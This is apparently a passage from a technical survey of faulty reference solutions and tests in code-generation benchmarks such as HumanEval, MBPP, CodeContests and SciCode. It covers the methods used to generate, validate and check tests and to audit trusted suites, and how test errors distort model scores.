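The part after `or` applies to every month, so the reference rejects the 31st of December as well as the 31st of April. The condition for February has the same mistake and rejects the 30th of every month. Parentheses around the two checks on the day would fix both conditions. Liu and colleagues noticed the problem when EvalPlus generated the input 12-31-1999, for which the reference returns False. No original test had exposed it.

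The task allows 366 combinations of month and day, since it always accepts 29 February. The reference wrongly rejects 18 of them: the 30th of eleven months and the 31st of seven. If somebody extended the suite with random valid dates and recorded this reference's outputs as the expected results, about 4.9% of the new tests would be wrong. The chance of at least one wrong test would be 64% with 20 new tests and 99% with 100. A correct program would be more likely to fail as the suite grew, while a program with the same missing parentheses would pass every test.

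### Eighteen defective references

Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, as in problem 124. Five mishandled an edge case such as an empty list or string, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

To find these defects, they wrote their own solution for each task and compared its outputs with the original reference's. When two programs disagree on a valid input with one right answer, at least one is wrong. The method misses mistakes that both programs share and mistakes that the inputs don't expose. For example, the two solutions to problem 124 would have agreed if every generated date had fallen before the 30th. There may therefore be more than 18 defects.

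A slow reference solution harms correct programs less than a wrong reference does, because its outputs are still right. But EvalPlus bases its time limits partly on how long the reference takes, so a slow reference would let slow programs pass.

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, ran the 164 original reference solutions on the HumanEval+ tests, and 21 failed. They excluded five because the task statements were too ambiguous to show whether the reference was wrong. The other 16 had defects involving edge cases, unusual inputs or speed.

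They then had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for these 16 tasks, to see whether a language model could expose the defects. Some tests were examples with an expected output. Others checked a property that every output should have, for instance that the largest element of a list equals the last element after sorting. Each kind exposed 11 of the 16 defects, and together they exposed 13, including the one in problem 124. This is a promising way to check references without writing a second solution for every task. However, Tanaka and colleagues first removed the generated tests that were wrong. Somebody checking an unfamiliar benchmark would have to work out, each time the reference failed a test, which of the two was at fault.

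Nobody appears to have published an audit of HumanEval-ET or MBPP-ET, although *ClarifyGPT* and *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* both present them as more reliable for evaluation than the original tests. HumanEval-ET may well contain errors, because the CodeScore team described its extended tests in January 2023, four months before Liu and colleagues released their corrected references. If the team recorded the outputs of HumanEval's original references and never replaced them, up to 15 tasks could have wrong expected outputs (the 18 defective references minus the three that were only slow). A first audit would take little work, since someone could run the corrected references on the ET tests and examine each failure by hand.

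### Errors in the published tests

In *Position*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. For 46% of them, they found no sign that the developers had checked the quality of the data. The review relied on what the papers described, so some developers may have checked without mentioning it. The reviewers also examined 30 benchmarks more closely and found several errors in HumanEval and MBPP.

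One wrong reference solution is for a HumanEval task in which the function should return True if a dictionary's keys are all lower-case strings or all upper-case strings. The solution records the case of the first key and compares the second key with it, but a misplaced `break` then ends the loop even if the two match. For a dictionary with the keys "a", "b" and "C", it returns True without checking "C".

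Two of the three tests for MBPP's task 461 are wrong, so a correct function fails them. The task is to count the capital letters in a string, but these tests expect 1 for "PYthon" and 1 for "BigData", which each have two. The third test correctly expects 0 for "program". A function that looked only at the first letter would return all three expected values, so somebody quite likely recorded them from a program with that bug.

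Cao and colleagues also show an MBPP reference solution that can't run on some inputs. It should find the minimum number of operations that make two numbers equal, but if the first number is larger, it calls a function named `swap` that doesn't exist. The code therefore gives no output for about half of all pairs of numbers. A suite built from its outputs would contain only pairs in which the first number is no larger than the second, so it would accept a program that gets all the others wrong.

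These examples don't show how often such errors affect scores. For MBPP, *MHPP* (2024), which presents a harder set of Python tasks, attributes 18.82% of the errors it examined to the tasks themselves, with 10.59% due to unclear descriptions and 8.23% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. These percentages are consistent with 9 and 7 errors out of 85, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that flawed tasks caused a noticeable share of the failures on MBPP.

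### Inputs that the task forbids

A reference that is correct for every allowed input can still produce bad tests when it is given other inputs, as in the earlier example of a binary search on an unsorted list. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that some mutated inputs in CodeContests are zero where the problem statement specifies a positive integer. Two correct programs for counting the digits of a positive integer can differ on zero, which Liu and colleagues call "undefined behavior". A program that converts the number to text and counts the characters returns 1, while one that divides by ten until it reaches zero and counts the divisions returns 0. If either program is the reference, the other fails the test.

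Some rules concern the structure of the whole input, which makes them easier to break by accident. Wang and colleagues use the example of topological sorting, in which a program must order items so that certain items come before others. Suppose 1 must come before 2, 2 before 3, and 1 before 3. The only right answer is 1, 2, 3. If a mutation swaps the numbers in the last requirement, 3 must come before 1, and the requirements form a cycle that no order can satisfy.

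A common method for this task repeatedly prints an item that doesn't have to come after any remaining item. With the cycle, every item has to come after another, so the program prints nothing. Another method follows each chain of rules to its end and prints the items in reverse, and may print all three numbers in an order that depends on where it starts. Every number in the mutated input is within the allowed range, so a range check would not catch the mistake.

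People make these errors too. Wang and colleagues mention that Problem J at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, an international programming contest for university students, had an incorrect test case because of an oversight by the problem setter. Contracts like EvalPlus's or separate validator programs can filter out forbidden inputs if they cover all the rules.

Forbidden inputs are harmful mainly because they cause correct programs to be rejected, but they also reduce the number of valid tests in a suite of fixed size. If a generator stops at 200 tests and a third of them are invalid, the suite has about 133 valid tests.

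### Right answers that fail

*Large Language Monkeys* checked the CodeContests tests by running them on the dataset's own "correct" solutions. Of the 122 problems in the test split that had Python 3 solutions, 35 (29%) had at least one "correct" solution that failed. The paper gives two reasons, forbidden inputs and problems with several right answers, but doesn't break down the 35 problems by cause.

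The 29% is a share of problems, and a problem counts even if only one of its many solutions failed, so the tests could reject a much smaller share of correct programs. A few of the failed solutions may also be wrong, since contest sites sometimes accept incorrect programs.

The AlphaCode team kept a generated test only if 30 correct solutions agreed on the output, but correct solutions outside that sample can still fail the test. If 2% of correct solutions print a different right answer on some input, a sample of 30 will miss all of them 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). The test then stays in the suite and rejects that 2%. Giving a model many attempts, which *Large Language Monkeys* compares to rolling dice, can hide the problem. If a model writes only correct programs and a fifth of them print the recorded answer, its pass@1 on the task is 0.2 but its pass@10 is about 0.89.

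Benchmarks for scientific code have similar problems. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited SciCode, a benchmark of research problems divided into programming steps. One problem requires a QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of two others, Q and R. Reversing the sign of the last column of Q and of the last diagonal entry of R leaves the product unchanged, so both versions are valid. The test accepted only one, and the prompt didn't specify which. Hu and colleagues counted 77 defects in which the expected answer depended on an unstated convention like this one.

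The order of the output can have the same effect. *Large Language Monkeys* describes two tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, that involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference repairs sort the items and always pass, but some model-written repairs don't sort them and pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order. These passes are wrong acceptances if the order matters to the user; otherwise the failures are wrong rejections, and the test should ignore the order. The paper found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program, and some occasionally rejected even the reference repair.

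Rounding can make a correct answer fail a test that requires fractions to match exactly. In Python, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding the last two first gives 0.6. A test with a tolerance of a millionth accepts both results. This doesn't help with very large numbers, because the fractional numbers Python can store get further apart as they grow. Near a trillion, the gap between neighbouring values is about 0.0001, so two results that differ at all differ by more than a millionth. A tolerance relative to the size of the answer works better there.

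Hu and colleagues found 13 tolerances in SciCode that were too tight. In one case, the expected value was just rounding error. Another 22 defects involved random numbers. Two correct simulations with the same random seed can get different results if they draw the numbers in a different order, so a test should compare statistical properties, such as the mean over many runs.

The grading machine's software and speed also affect results. EvalPlus's developers relaxed their time limits because of differences in speed. Hu and colleagues ran each program under two sets of NumPy and SciPy versions, Python's main libraries for numerical work, and accepted it if it passed with either. As a result, each model passed 7 to 9 more of the 287 steps.

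### When the statement leaves the answer open

MBPP's task 294 asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number. The tests expect the largest integer, so a program given a list of 3, 7.5, 5 and some text must return 5 to pass, although 7.5 is the more natural answer.

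Richter and Papadakis list 12 MBPP tasks with such problems. They classify four as ambiguous, five as incomplete and three as contradictory. Cao and colleagues give another example, an MBPP task to "calculate the dogs' years" that doesn't include the conversion formula.

One can reasonably argue that the reference defines the task in these cases, since somebody has to decide what a program should do with a list of mixed numbers. All models face the same tests, so none has an unfair advantage. Making good guesses about what a vague request means is also part of a programmer's job. Richter and Papadakis themselves judge correctness by the benchmark's intended behaviour in their experiments.

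Those experiments show why the argument is weak. They compared MBPP+ with versions that had vaguer task descriptions but the same tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass@1 of 79.7% with the original descriptions, 44.0% with ambiguous ones, and 39.1% with ones that left out a requirement, although the model was equally capable each time. Even with 25 attempts at each ambiguous task, it solved only 52.1% of them, so often none of its attempts followed the intended reading.

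On HumanEval+, a similar change lowered its pass@1 by only 5 points, from 92.9% to 87.9%. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller drop to the worked examples in the task descriptions, which clarify some of what the text leaves unspecified. The argument that the reference defines the task is therefore much stronger when the prompt includes enough examples to infer the intended behaviour. Without them, a failure may only mean that the generated code follows a different sensible reading of the task.

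Models are probably not all in the same position either, because a model that has seen the reference solution in training already knows which reading of a vague task to choose. It can pass by remembering the benchmark, while a stronger model that hasn't seen it fails. *MHPP* ran a tool for detecting leaked test data on MBPP and found that 65.4% of its test tasks were contaminated.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Zhaohe Dong, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many failures are caused by vague task statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,080 programs for HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two for each of 540 tasks. Of these, 110 passed the tests the model could see but failed the hidden ones. Two language models rated these failures and agreed that in 68 of them (62%), the task's text didn't determine the expected value.

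The figure is uncertain because no human rated the programs, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that had run the experiments. The 12 MBPP tasks listed by Richter and Papadakis provide some outside support. Eleven of them were among the failures, and the raters had classified nine of those eleven as undetermined. If the ratings are roughly right, most of the programs that only the hidden tests rejected were not clearly wrong. That share was probably lower for the models of 2023, which made more genuine mistakes. A strong model solves most of the clearly specified tasks, so vague ones make up more of its failures.

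### What one bad test costs

Suppose a correct program is run on a suite of n tests and fails b of them because those tests are bad in one of these ways. Its pass ratio is 1 − b/n, and its strict score is 0 if b is 1 or more. A single bad test lowers the pass ratio to 0.67 in a suite of three tests, 0.99 in a suite of 100, and 0.9987 in a suite of 764.

Across a whole benchmark, wrong expected outputs can lower pass@1 much more than the average pass ratio. If a HumanEval suite had at least one wrong expected output for each of the 15 tasks whose references have wrong logic or unhandled edge cases, a model that wrote only correct programs would have a pass@1 of 149/164, or 90.9%. If 5% of the tests for each of those tasks were wrong, its average pass ratio would still be 99.5%.

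The pass ratio is therefore much less sensitive to a few bad tests, but it can't show whether the program or the suite is at fault. On random valid dates in problem 124, a correct program tested against the defective reference's outputs would have a pass ratio of about 0.95, and so would the defective reference tested against correct outputs. A short suite can also give a wrong program a much higher pass ratio than a correct one. In MBPP's task 461, a correct function has a pass ratio of 1/3, while a function that checks only the first letter has a pass ratio of 1.

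SciCode shows the same contrast between partial and all-or-nothing credit with real models. A model solves a problem only if it passes every step, and problems average about 4.5 steps. The share of steps passed gives partial credit much as a pass ratio does, but it isn't a pass ratio, because each step has several tests and counts only if all of them pass. Hu and colleagues found 192 defects that could reject correct solutions. These defects affected 155 of the 287 steps (54%) but 58 of the 64 problems (91%), because a defect in any step affects the whole problem.

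After the benchmark was corrected, the twelve tested models passed 29 to 40 percentage points more of the steps and solved 53 to 70 points more of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol went from passing 58.2% of the steps to 98.3%, and from solving 15 of the 64 problems to 59.

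## 2025 and 2026: programs that generate inputs, check them and label the outputs

Many of the wrong rejections described so far come from inputs that break a task's rules or from comparisons that accept only one right answer. Contest organisers guard against both by writing three programs for each task: a *generator* that produces inputs, a *validator* that checks whether an input follows the rules, and a *checker* that decides whether an output is acceptable. Writing these programs takes skill, and doing it by hand for thousands of tasks was impractical, but by 2025 language models could program well enough to do it. Wang and colleagues had a model write these programs for 11,690 of the CodeContests problems, and several other teams built similar systems.

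### Why the model writes a program

A language model that writes a test input directly has to output every character of it, so it can't produce a graph with a million points. *rStar-Coder* (2025), which presents a training set of 418,000 contest problems, compared writing inputs directly with writing programs that generate them, using 1,000 problems. When GPT-4o wrote the inputs itself, their sizes (the length of a list, for example) were mostly between 1 and 100 and never exceeded 1,000. When it wrote generators, the sizes were spread evenly up to 100,000.

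The original CodeContests tests mainly lacked large inputs, which let many correct but slow programs pass. To fill this gap, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* had a model write ten generators for each problem, each of which supplied 15 candidate tests. The slowest 5% of running times started at about 0.15 seconds on the original tests and about 1.3 seconds on the new tests designed to measure speed, which makes it much easier to tell a fast program from a slow one.

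### A generator for a task with a structural rule

Topological sorting, the earlier task of ordering items by requirements such as "1 must come before 2", allows no cycles among the requirements.

Mutation breaks this rule more often as inputs get larger. Suppose an input has n items and specifies which item in every pair must come first, so that only one order is right. If a mutation reverses one of these requirements, the input stays valid only if the two items are next to each other in that order. There are n − 1 such pairs out of n(n − 1)/2, so the share of valid mutations is 2/n, which is two thirds for three items and 2% for 100.

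A generator can avoid cycles by shuffling the items into a hidden order, then repeatedly picking two items at random and requiring the one that comes earlier in that order to come before the other. The hidden order satisfies every requirement, so there can be no cycle, however many items there are.

The shuffling prevents 1, 2, 3 and so on from being a right answer to every test. If the generator instead avoided cycles by always requiring the smaller number to come first, a program that ignored the requirements and counted upwards would pass the whole suite.

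Wang and colleagues asked the model to list the task's rules and the mistakes that programmers would probably make, and then to write a generator with options for the size and type of input. For topological sorting, the options might include the number of items and a choice of one long chain, a random set of requirements or no requirements. The model also supplied about 20 commands that run the generator with different options. The random numbers depend on the text of the command, so the same command gives the same input on any machine, and adding a meaningless label to the command gives a new input. Running each command once produced an average of 25 tests per problem, and running it five times produced 98.

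The names of the options don't guarantee variety. One published generator is for a Codeforces problem about a garden with up to seven buildings. It has "line" and "block" options for arranging the buildings, but the code for the two is identical. Both fill the first row from the left and continue in the next row if they run out of space.

### Validators that miss a rule

A validator for topological sorting can repeatedly remove an item that doesn't have to come after any remaining item. If items remain but none can be removed, the input contains a cycle. In the system of Wang and colleagues, the validator reports which rule an input breaks, and the model uses the report to correct the generator.

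The validator may be wrong too. Wang and colleagues run it on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which catches many validators that reject valid inputs. This check can't catch a validator that leaves out a rule, and they acknowledge having no automatic way to find such omissions.

The example validator does not fully enforce two rules of its problem, Color the Map Extreme, which asks for the smallest number of colours that can paint a map so that neighbouring countries differ. The countries are polygons, and the problem statement says that no two of them overlap. To detect overlaps, the validator looks for a corner of one country strictly inside another, or for borders that cross. Two identical squares have neither, so it accepts them although they overlap completely. It also never checks the rule that an input contains at most 35 maps.

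The first omission could cause a correct program to be rejected. Four colours are always enough for a map without overlaps, so a correct program may answer 4 as soon as it has ruled out three. But five identical, overlapping squares all share borders with one another and need five colours. A reference solution that tried every number of colours would return 5, and the correct program would fail the test. This could happen only if the generator produced such a map, but the validator is meant to catch that kind of mistake.

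*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) chooses validators more carefully. For each problem, a model writes ten valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. This should remove many programming errors. It helps less when the model overlooks a rule, because the rule may then be missing from both the inputs and the validators, which the same model writes.

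### Checkers for problems with several right answers

Without any requirements, n items have n! valid orders, or 3,628,800 for ten items, so storing all the right answers is impractical. A checker for topological sorting checks that the output contains each item exactly once, and then that the first item of every requirement comes before the second. For the CodeContests problem about remainders, a checker would divide P by both numbers and compare the remainders. It would accept 2 and 3 for P = 7, which the original tests could reject.

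For most problems, Wang and colleagues provide ready-made checkers that compare whole numbers, allow a small error in fractions, or accept "yes" in upper or lower case. About a quarter of Codeforces problems have several right answers, and the model writes a special checker only when it classifies a problem as one of these. The system tests each checker on the sample output from the problem statement. Wang and colleagues found that faulty checkers mostly rejected right answers.

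Models still have difficulty writing these special checkers. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write checkers for 700 problems that needed one, and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 tests. Only 334 were valid at first. After a model reviewed and repaired the checkers, 426 (61%) were valid. A dataset that relied on these checkers would therefore have unreliable verdicts on more than a third of such problems.

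In an interactive problem, the program receives its input in stages. For example, it may have to find a secret number by sending queries, so the tests need another program, an *interactor*, to respond. Zhou and colleagues use mutants, which are altered copies of the reference solution, to choose the interactor. The model writes three candidates, and the system gives priority to those that accept the reference solution, then picks the one among them that rejects the most mutants.

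### Outputs from one program or two

A valid input still needs an expected output, which Wang and colleagues get by running a solution from the dataset, as Dong and colleagues did in 2023. This works for contest problems because people have already solved them, but other tasks may have no trusted solution.

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, avoid this by producing the solution and tests before the problem statement. A model turns a piece of code from GitHub into a complete solution and writes test inputs for it. A sandbox runs the solution and records the outputs. The model then writes a problem statement to match the solution and its tests. The benchmark has 3,920 tasks in 20 programming languages, with an average of 9.6 tests per task.

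The recorded outputs always match the reference solution, but they may conflict with the problem statement. If the solution ignores negative numbers and the statement doesn't say so, a program that handles them sensibly will fail. Chou and colleagues used another model to look for such mismatches. Six people then checked tasks in six of the languages and judged 87.6% of them valid, so by their count about one in eight was still defective.

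A model that solved every valid task and failed every defective one would therefore score 87.6% in these languages. Claude Opus 4, the best model on the benchmark overall, scored 44.6% in them. If it failed all the defective tasks, it solved about 51% of the valid ones.

Filtering out easy tasks probably raised the share of defective ones. Chou and colleagues discarded every task that a weaker model solved in all ten attempts, which removed 25.1% of the Python tasks. A task whose tests contradict its statement would rarely be discarded this way. In a set of 1,000 tasks with 93 defective ones, removing 251 sound tasks would raise the defective share from 9.3% to 12.4%. AutoCodeBench-Lite, the shorter version of the benchmark, should have fewer defects because it leaves out tasks with fewer than two passes among all the tested models.

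Fu and colleagues run two existing solutions on each generated input and keep the input only if the outputs match. In the earlier example, where each solution had an independent 5% chance of mishandling an unusual input, at most 0.25% of such inputs would be kept with a wrong output. The rule would discard about 10% of them, compared with 79% when 30 solutions have to agree. Two references are therefore a good compromise if their mistakes are independent.

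But this method has no validator, and agreement can't replace one, because two solutions can agree on an input that the task forbids. Fu and colleagues point out that solutions also sometimes disagree on valid inputs, because of rounding or because there are several right answers. It would make sense to use both a validator and an agreement check.

Zhou and colleagues also invent new problems, for which no human solution exists. Their model writes an efficient solution and a simple one that tries every possibility, and the system rejects the problem if the two disagree. The two programs work differently, so they are less likely to contain the same programming error. This check raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. The simple program may be too slow to finish on large inputs, and those outputs then depend on the efficient solution alone.

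### Why agreement fails when solutions share a mistake

*rStar-Coder* uses agreement between solutions to label a much larger collection. It started with 37,754 problems that people had written and solved, and a model generated about 1.57 million new ones from them. For each new problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote 16 solutions, which the system ran on at least 50 inputs. If at least 60% of the solutions (10 of 16) agreed on the output for every input, the system accepted both the outputs and those solutions. For problems based on difficult Codeforces problems, the threshold was 40%, so seven solutions were enough. The system kept about a quarter of the new problems.

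The argument for this method is that correct solutions all give the same answers, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways. This is convincing for careless errors. If each of the 16 solutions has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten or more are wrong is about 0.02%, and they would also have to give the same wrong outputs.

It is much less convincing for misunderstandings, because all 16 solutions come from the same model. If the model misreads 3% of problems, and misreads each of them the same way every time, all 16 solutions to those problems will agree on the wrong outputs, and a thousand more from the same model wouldn't help. Something similar happened in MBPP's task 294, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number although the tests expected the largest integer, so a vote among its solutions would have chosen the largest number.

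*rStar-Coder* tested majority voting on 3,150 inputs from 64 of the human-written problems. The outputs chosen by vote matched those of the original solutions in 96.8% of cases. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, without running programs, only 12.7% of the outputs were right.

The effect of the remaining 3.2%, or about 100 wrong outputs, depends on how they are distributed. Each problem had about 49 inputs, so the errors could all come from two or three misunderstood problems, leaving the other suites perfect. If the errors were spread at random, a suite of 50 tests would have an 80% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.968⁵⁰), and a correct program would fail most problems under the strict rule. The errors are probably closer to clustered than random, because shared misunderstandings would produce several wrong outputs on the same problem. Accuracy may also be lower for the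 invented problems, since people had already written and solved the 64 in the trial.

### A reference with a proof

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) uses proof instead of agreement to check its reference solutions. The benchmark has 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a reference solution in Rust and a formal specification. The specification consists of *preconditions* that every input must satisfy and *postconditions* that every output must satisfy. A tool called Verus checks a proof that the solution meets the specification for every allowed input.

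One of the problems asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Its preconditions state that the list is in order, has at most 100,000 elements, and contains only numbers between minus one billion and one billion. The generator also needs a proof, checked by Verus, that all its possible outputs satisfy these preconditions, so it can't produce an unsorted list, which a solution based on binary search would mishandle. A validator, by contrast, checks inputs one at a time. The generators supplied an average of 246.4 tests per problem.

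The proof shows only that the program matches the specification, so people still have to check that the specification matches the English statement. Xie and colleagues tested the specifications by creating wrong outputs and checking whether the postconditions rejected them. For the sorted-list problem, an early version of the specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions, because nothing required a position to be either −1 (for "not found") or at least 0. They found 60 such gaps, in about 6% of the problems, although experts had already reviewed the specifications.

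Xie and colleagues could run this test automatically on only 85% of the postconditions. If gaps were equally common in the rest, about ten more specifications would have had one, and human reviewers would have had to find them. A gap would let some incorrect programs pass the proof, but it doesn't make the recorded outputs wrong. LeetCode or Codeforces had also accepted every reference solution, which was a second safeguard against incorrect programs.

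This is the most reliable of these methods, but it works for the fewest problems. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need fractions or certain data structures, because Verus can't handle them. They also dropped a problem if an AI agent and then a human expert each failed to complete the proof within 20 minutes. The remaining problems are fairly easy for current models. GPT-5.5 solved 97.51% of them from the English description. The reference is more likely to be wrong on harder problems, but it is also harder to prove correct for them.

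### How to grade a suite

Running a test suite on programs already known to be correct or incorrect shows how accurately it classifies them. The usual measures are the share of correct programs it accepts and the share of incorrect programs it rejects. If passing counts as positive, these are the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

A test suite must be measured on both correct and incorrect programs, because a suite with a single impossible test rejects them all. Wang and colleagues found that this was common in CodeContests. They ran 1.72 million human submissions, up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect for each of 10,166 problems, on the old and new tests. On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the incorrect submissions but accepted at most 10% of the correct ones, so even a very good model could hardly ever solve these problems.

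Wang and colleagues then counted the problems on which a suite got at least 90% right on both measures. With 98 new tests per problem, the count was almost twice that of the old suite, which has about 101 tests per problem. With only 25 new tests per problem, the count was still over 80% higher than the old suite's, so the improvement came from better tests and checkers rather than from more tests.

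Zhou and colleagues compared their own tests with four other suites on the same 7,538 problems. Two of these suites are new here. TACO contains inputs that a language model wrote directly. HardTests, a collection of 47,136 problems by He, Choi and colleagues (2025), combines such inputs with the output of generators, filters them with validators, and takes the expected outputs from existing solutions. For each problem, Zhou and colleagues used 13 correct and 13 incorrect human submissions from CodeContests. All figures are percentages:

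| Suite | Correct programs rejected | Incorrect programs accepted | Agreement with the known verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3 | 7.7 | 72.9 |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6 | 8.6 | 79.9 |
| TACO | 26.9 | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| HardTests | 25.8 | 12.1 | 81.0 |
| AutoCode | 14.1 | 3.7 | 91.1 |

CodeContests+ rejects far fewer correct programs than CodeContests but accepts slightly more incorrect ones. Forbidden inputs make both correct and incorrect programs fail, so CodeContests was probably rejecting some incorrect programs for failing on inputs they didn't have to handle. The slight increase in accepted incorrect programs therefore doesn't mean that the tests in CodeContests+ are less thorough.

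Even CodeContests+ rejected almost a third of the correct programs, although all of its inputs had passed a validator. Incomplete validators and faulty checkers could explain part of this. Some of the known verdicts may also be wrong, and some programs that were fast enough on the contest site may have timed out on another machine. The totals aren't enough to separate these causes.

The differences between CodeContests+, TACO and HardTests are too small to support a ranking. Zhou and colleagues give margins of error of 0.2 or 0.3 points, which is about right if every submission is independent. But all 13 correct programs for a problem face the same tests, so one bad test can reject them all. If each problem's tests either accepted or rejected all 13 programs together, the margin for AutoCode's 14.1% would be about 0.8 points instead of 0.2. AutoCode's lead over the other suites is large enough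 to hold even with the wider margin.

### What these error rates do to a score

If a share c of a model's programs is correct, and a suite rejects a share r of the correct programs and accepts a share f of the incorrect ones, then:

measured pass@1 = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)f

Suppose the rates for human submissions also apply to a model's programs. These are the scores that three models of different ability would get:

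| True share of correct programs | Score on CodeContests+ | Score on AutoCode's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 38.5% | 44.8% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 77.7% |

Wrong acceptances more than double the weakest model's score on CodeContests+, while wrong rejections lower the strongest model's score by more than 27 points. Early work on extended tests focused on wrong acceptances, which made sense when models solved few problems, but wrong rejections matter much more for the models of 2026.

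AutoCode's tests did much better on 720 recent Codeforces problems, where they agreed with the official verdicts on 98.7% of programs, rejected 1.2% of the correct ones and accepted 1.3% of the incorrect ones. A small part of the improvement comes from the mix of programs. Only a quarter of these programs were correct, and on the older problems the tests made fewer mistakes on incorrect programs. With the error rates from the older problems, this mix alone would have raised agreement from 91.1% to 93.7%.

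The rest could have several causes. A stronger model, GPT-5, wrote the tests for the recent problems, whereas o3 wrote those for the older ones. The programs being judged came from language models instead of people, and the verdicts were more recent. The other suites don't cover these problems, so the result doesn't show how much better AutoCode is. Each problem had 33 programs, so even with 98.7% agreement, about one problem in seven had at least one disputed verdict.

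Zhou and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed or simplified. It uses three types of generated input: all possible small inputs, random and extreme inputs, and inputs designed to make slow programs run out of time. Omitting any one type raised wrong acceptances only from 1.3% to between 1.4% and 1.7%, so the types catch many of the same wrong programs. Simplifying the prompts did more harm, raising wrong rejections from 1.2% to 2.9%.

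### When the tests supply the verdicts

Grading a suite this way is only as reliable as the known verdicts. Most of them come from a contest site's own tests, which can be wrong. If 3% of the submissions labelled correct are actually incorrect, a perfect suite will appear to reject 3% of correct programs, and a weaker suite that misses the same mistakes as the site's tests will score better.

The problem is worse if the suite being graded is also used to decide which programs are correct. Fu and colleagues graded their tests on programs written by three DeepSeek models. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the CodeContests tests and all of their own. If one of their tests had a wrong expected output, every correct program that failed it would count as incorrect, and the bad test would get credit for rejecting it.

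They report a true positive rate of 91.4% and a true negative rate of 87.8%. The first figure doesn't fit the description. A program that passes all the tests must also pass any subset of them, so every suite in the comparison should accept 100% of the correct programs, apart from a few that run out of time on a second run. Yet the public tests, the shortest suite, have a rate of only 71.9%. The figure may instead be the share of accepted programs that are correct, which would be lower for a short suite because it lets more incorrect programs through. In any case, it isn't comparable with the rates from Wang and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues.

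*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* explains that when a program labelled correct fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the label may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable. The paper's system kept a new test only if human solutions agreed on its output. It then removed tests that caused too many crashes or timeouts, changed the labels of solutions that the tests contradicted, and dropped problems with too few correct solutions. Of 12,275 problems, 2,723 remained.

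Such strict filtering is reasonable for training data, where losing a good problem does little harm. But the corrected labels can't serve as independent evidence that the tests are good, because the tests helped to determine them. The earlier finding that generated tests lowered the pass rate of some supposedly correct programs is ambiguous in the same way, since some of those failures may come from bad tests and others from real mistakes that the contest site missed.

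Training a model on the tests and then evaluating it on a separate benchmark avoids this circularity. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on CodeContests and another on CodeContests+, rewarding only programs that passed every test. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the copy trained on CodeContests+ scored higher on easy problems (96.5% against 95.8%), medium ones (81.2% against 78.6%) and hard ones (34.0% against 32.9%). Both copies trained on the same set of problems, so the gains should come from the tests. But Wang and colleagues had chosen problems on which the new tests scored at least 90% on both measures, which favors those tests. Even so, the gains are small given how many correct programs the original tests reject.

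## 2025 and 2026: audits of suites that were already trusted

Contest sites supply most of the verdicts that researchers use to grade test suites. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, which appeared in August, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) retested 20,375 programs that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had accepted. They confirmed that at least 906 were wrong.

### Fifty new inputs per problem

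A coding agent is a language model that can run programs and revise its work based on the results. Xie and colleagues used five, including OpenAI's Codex CLI (not the 2021 Codex model) and Anthropic's Claude Code. They gave each agent the problem statement and one correct human solution for each of 106 AtCoder problems, and the agent wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. The agents could not see the official tests or the submissions being audited.

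The submissions came from CodeNet, a public collection of contest programs. Xie and colleagues took the first 200 accepted C++ programs for each problem, or all of them if there were fewer, and ran them on the new inputs.

Some of the inputs that exposed mistakes were tiny. In one problem, the input is a single number, and an accepted program prints 3 for the input 3 instead of the correct answer, 2. In another, about repeated passages in a string, an accepted program prints 0 for "aa" instead of 1.

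A program can fail a test because the expected output is wrong or the task forbids the input, so Xie and colleagues checked each failure in several ways. They took the expected output from the majority of eight accepted human solutions. A brute-force solution, which tries every possibility, could settle disputed outputs. The input also had to pass a validator, which a language model wrote from the problem statement alone. Each validator had to accept all the official inputs for its problem.

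These are the results for Codex CLI:

| Submissions | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer or crash on Codex CLI's inputs but not on the official tests | 746 |
| Timed out on the official tests when rerun | −10 |
| Failure didn't recur reliably | −7 |
| Most other accepted programs gave the same output | −125 |
| Differed from the expected output only by rounding | −15 |
| Confirmed as faulty | 589 |

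Of the 589, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. They cover 74 of the 106 problems, so the official suites were incomplete for most problems in the sample. Xie and colleagues then had a model write new solutions for these problems without access to the expected outputs, and none of those outputs turned out to be wrong.

### When eight references are wrong

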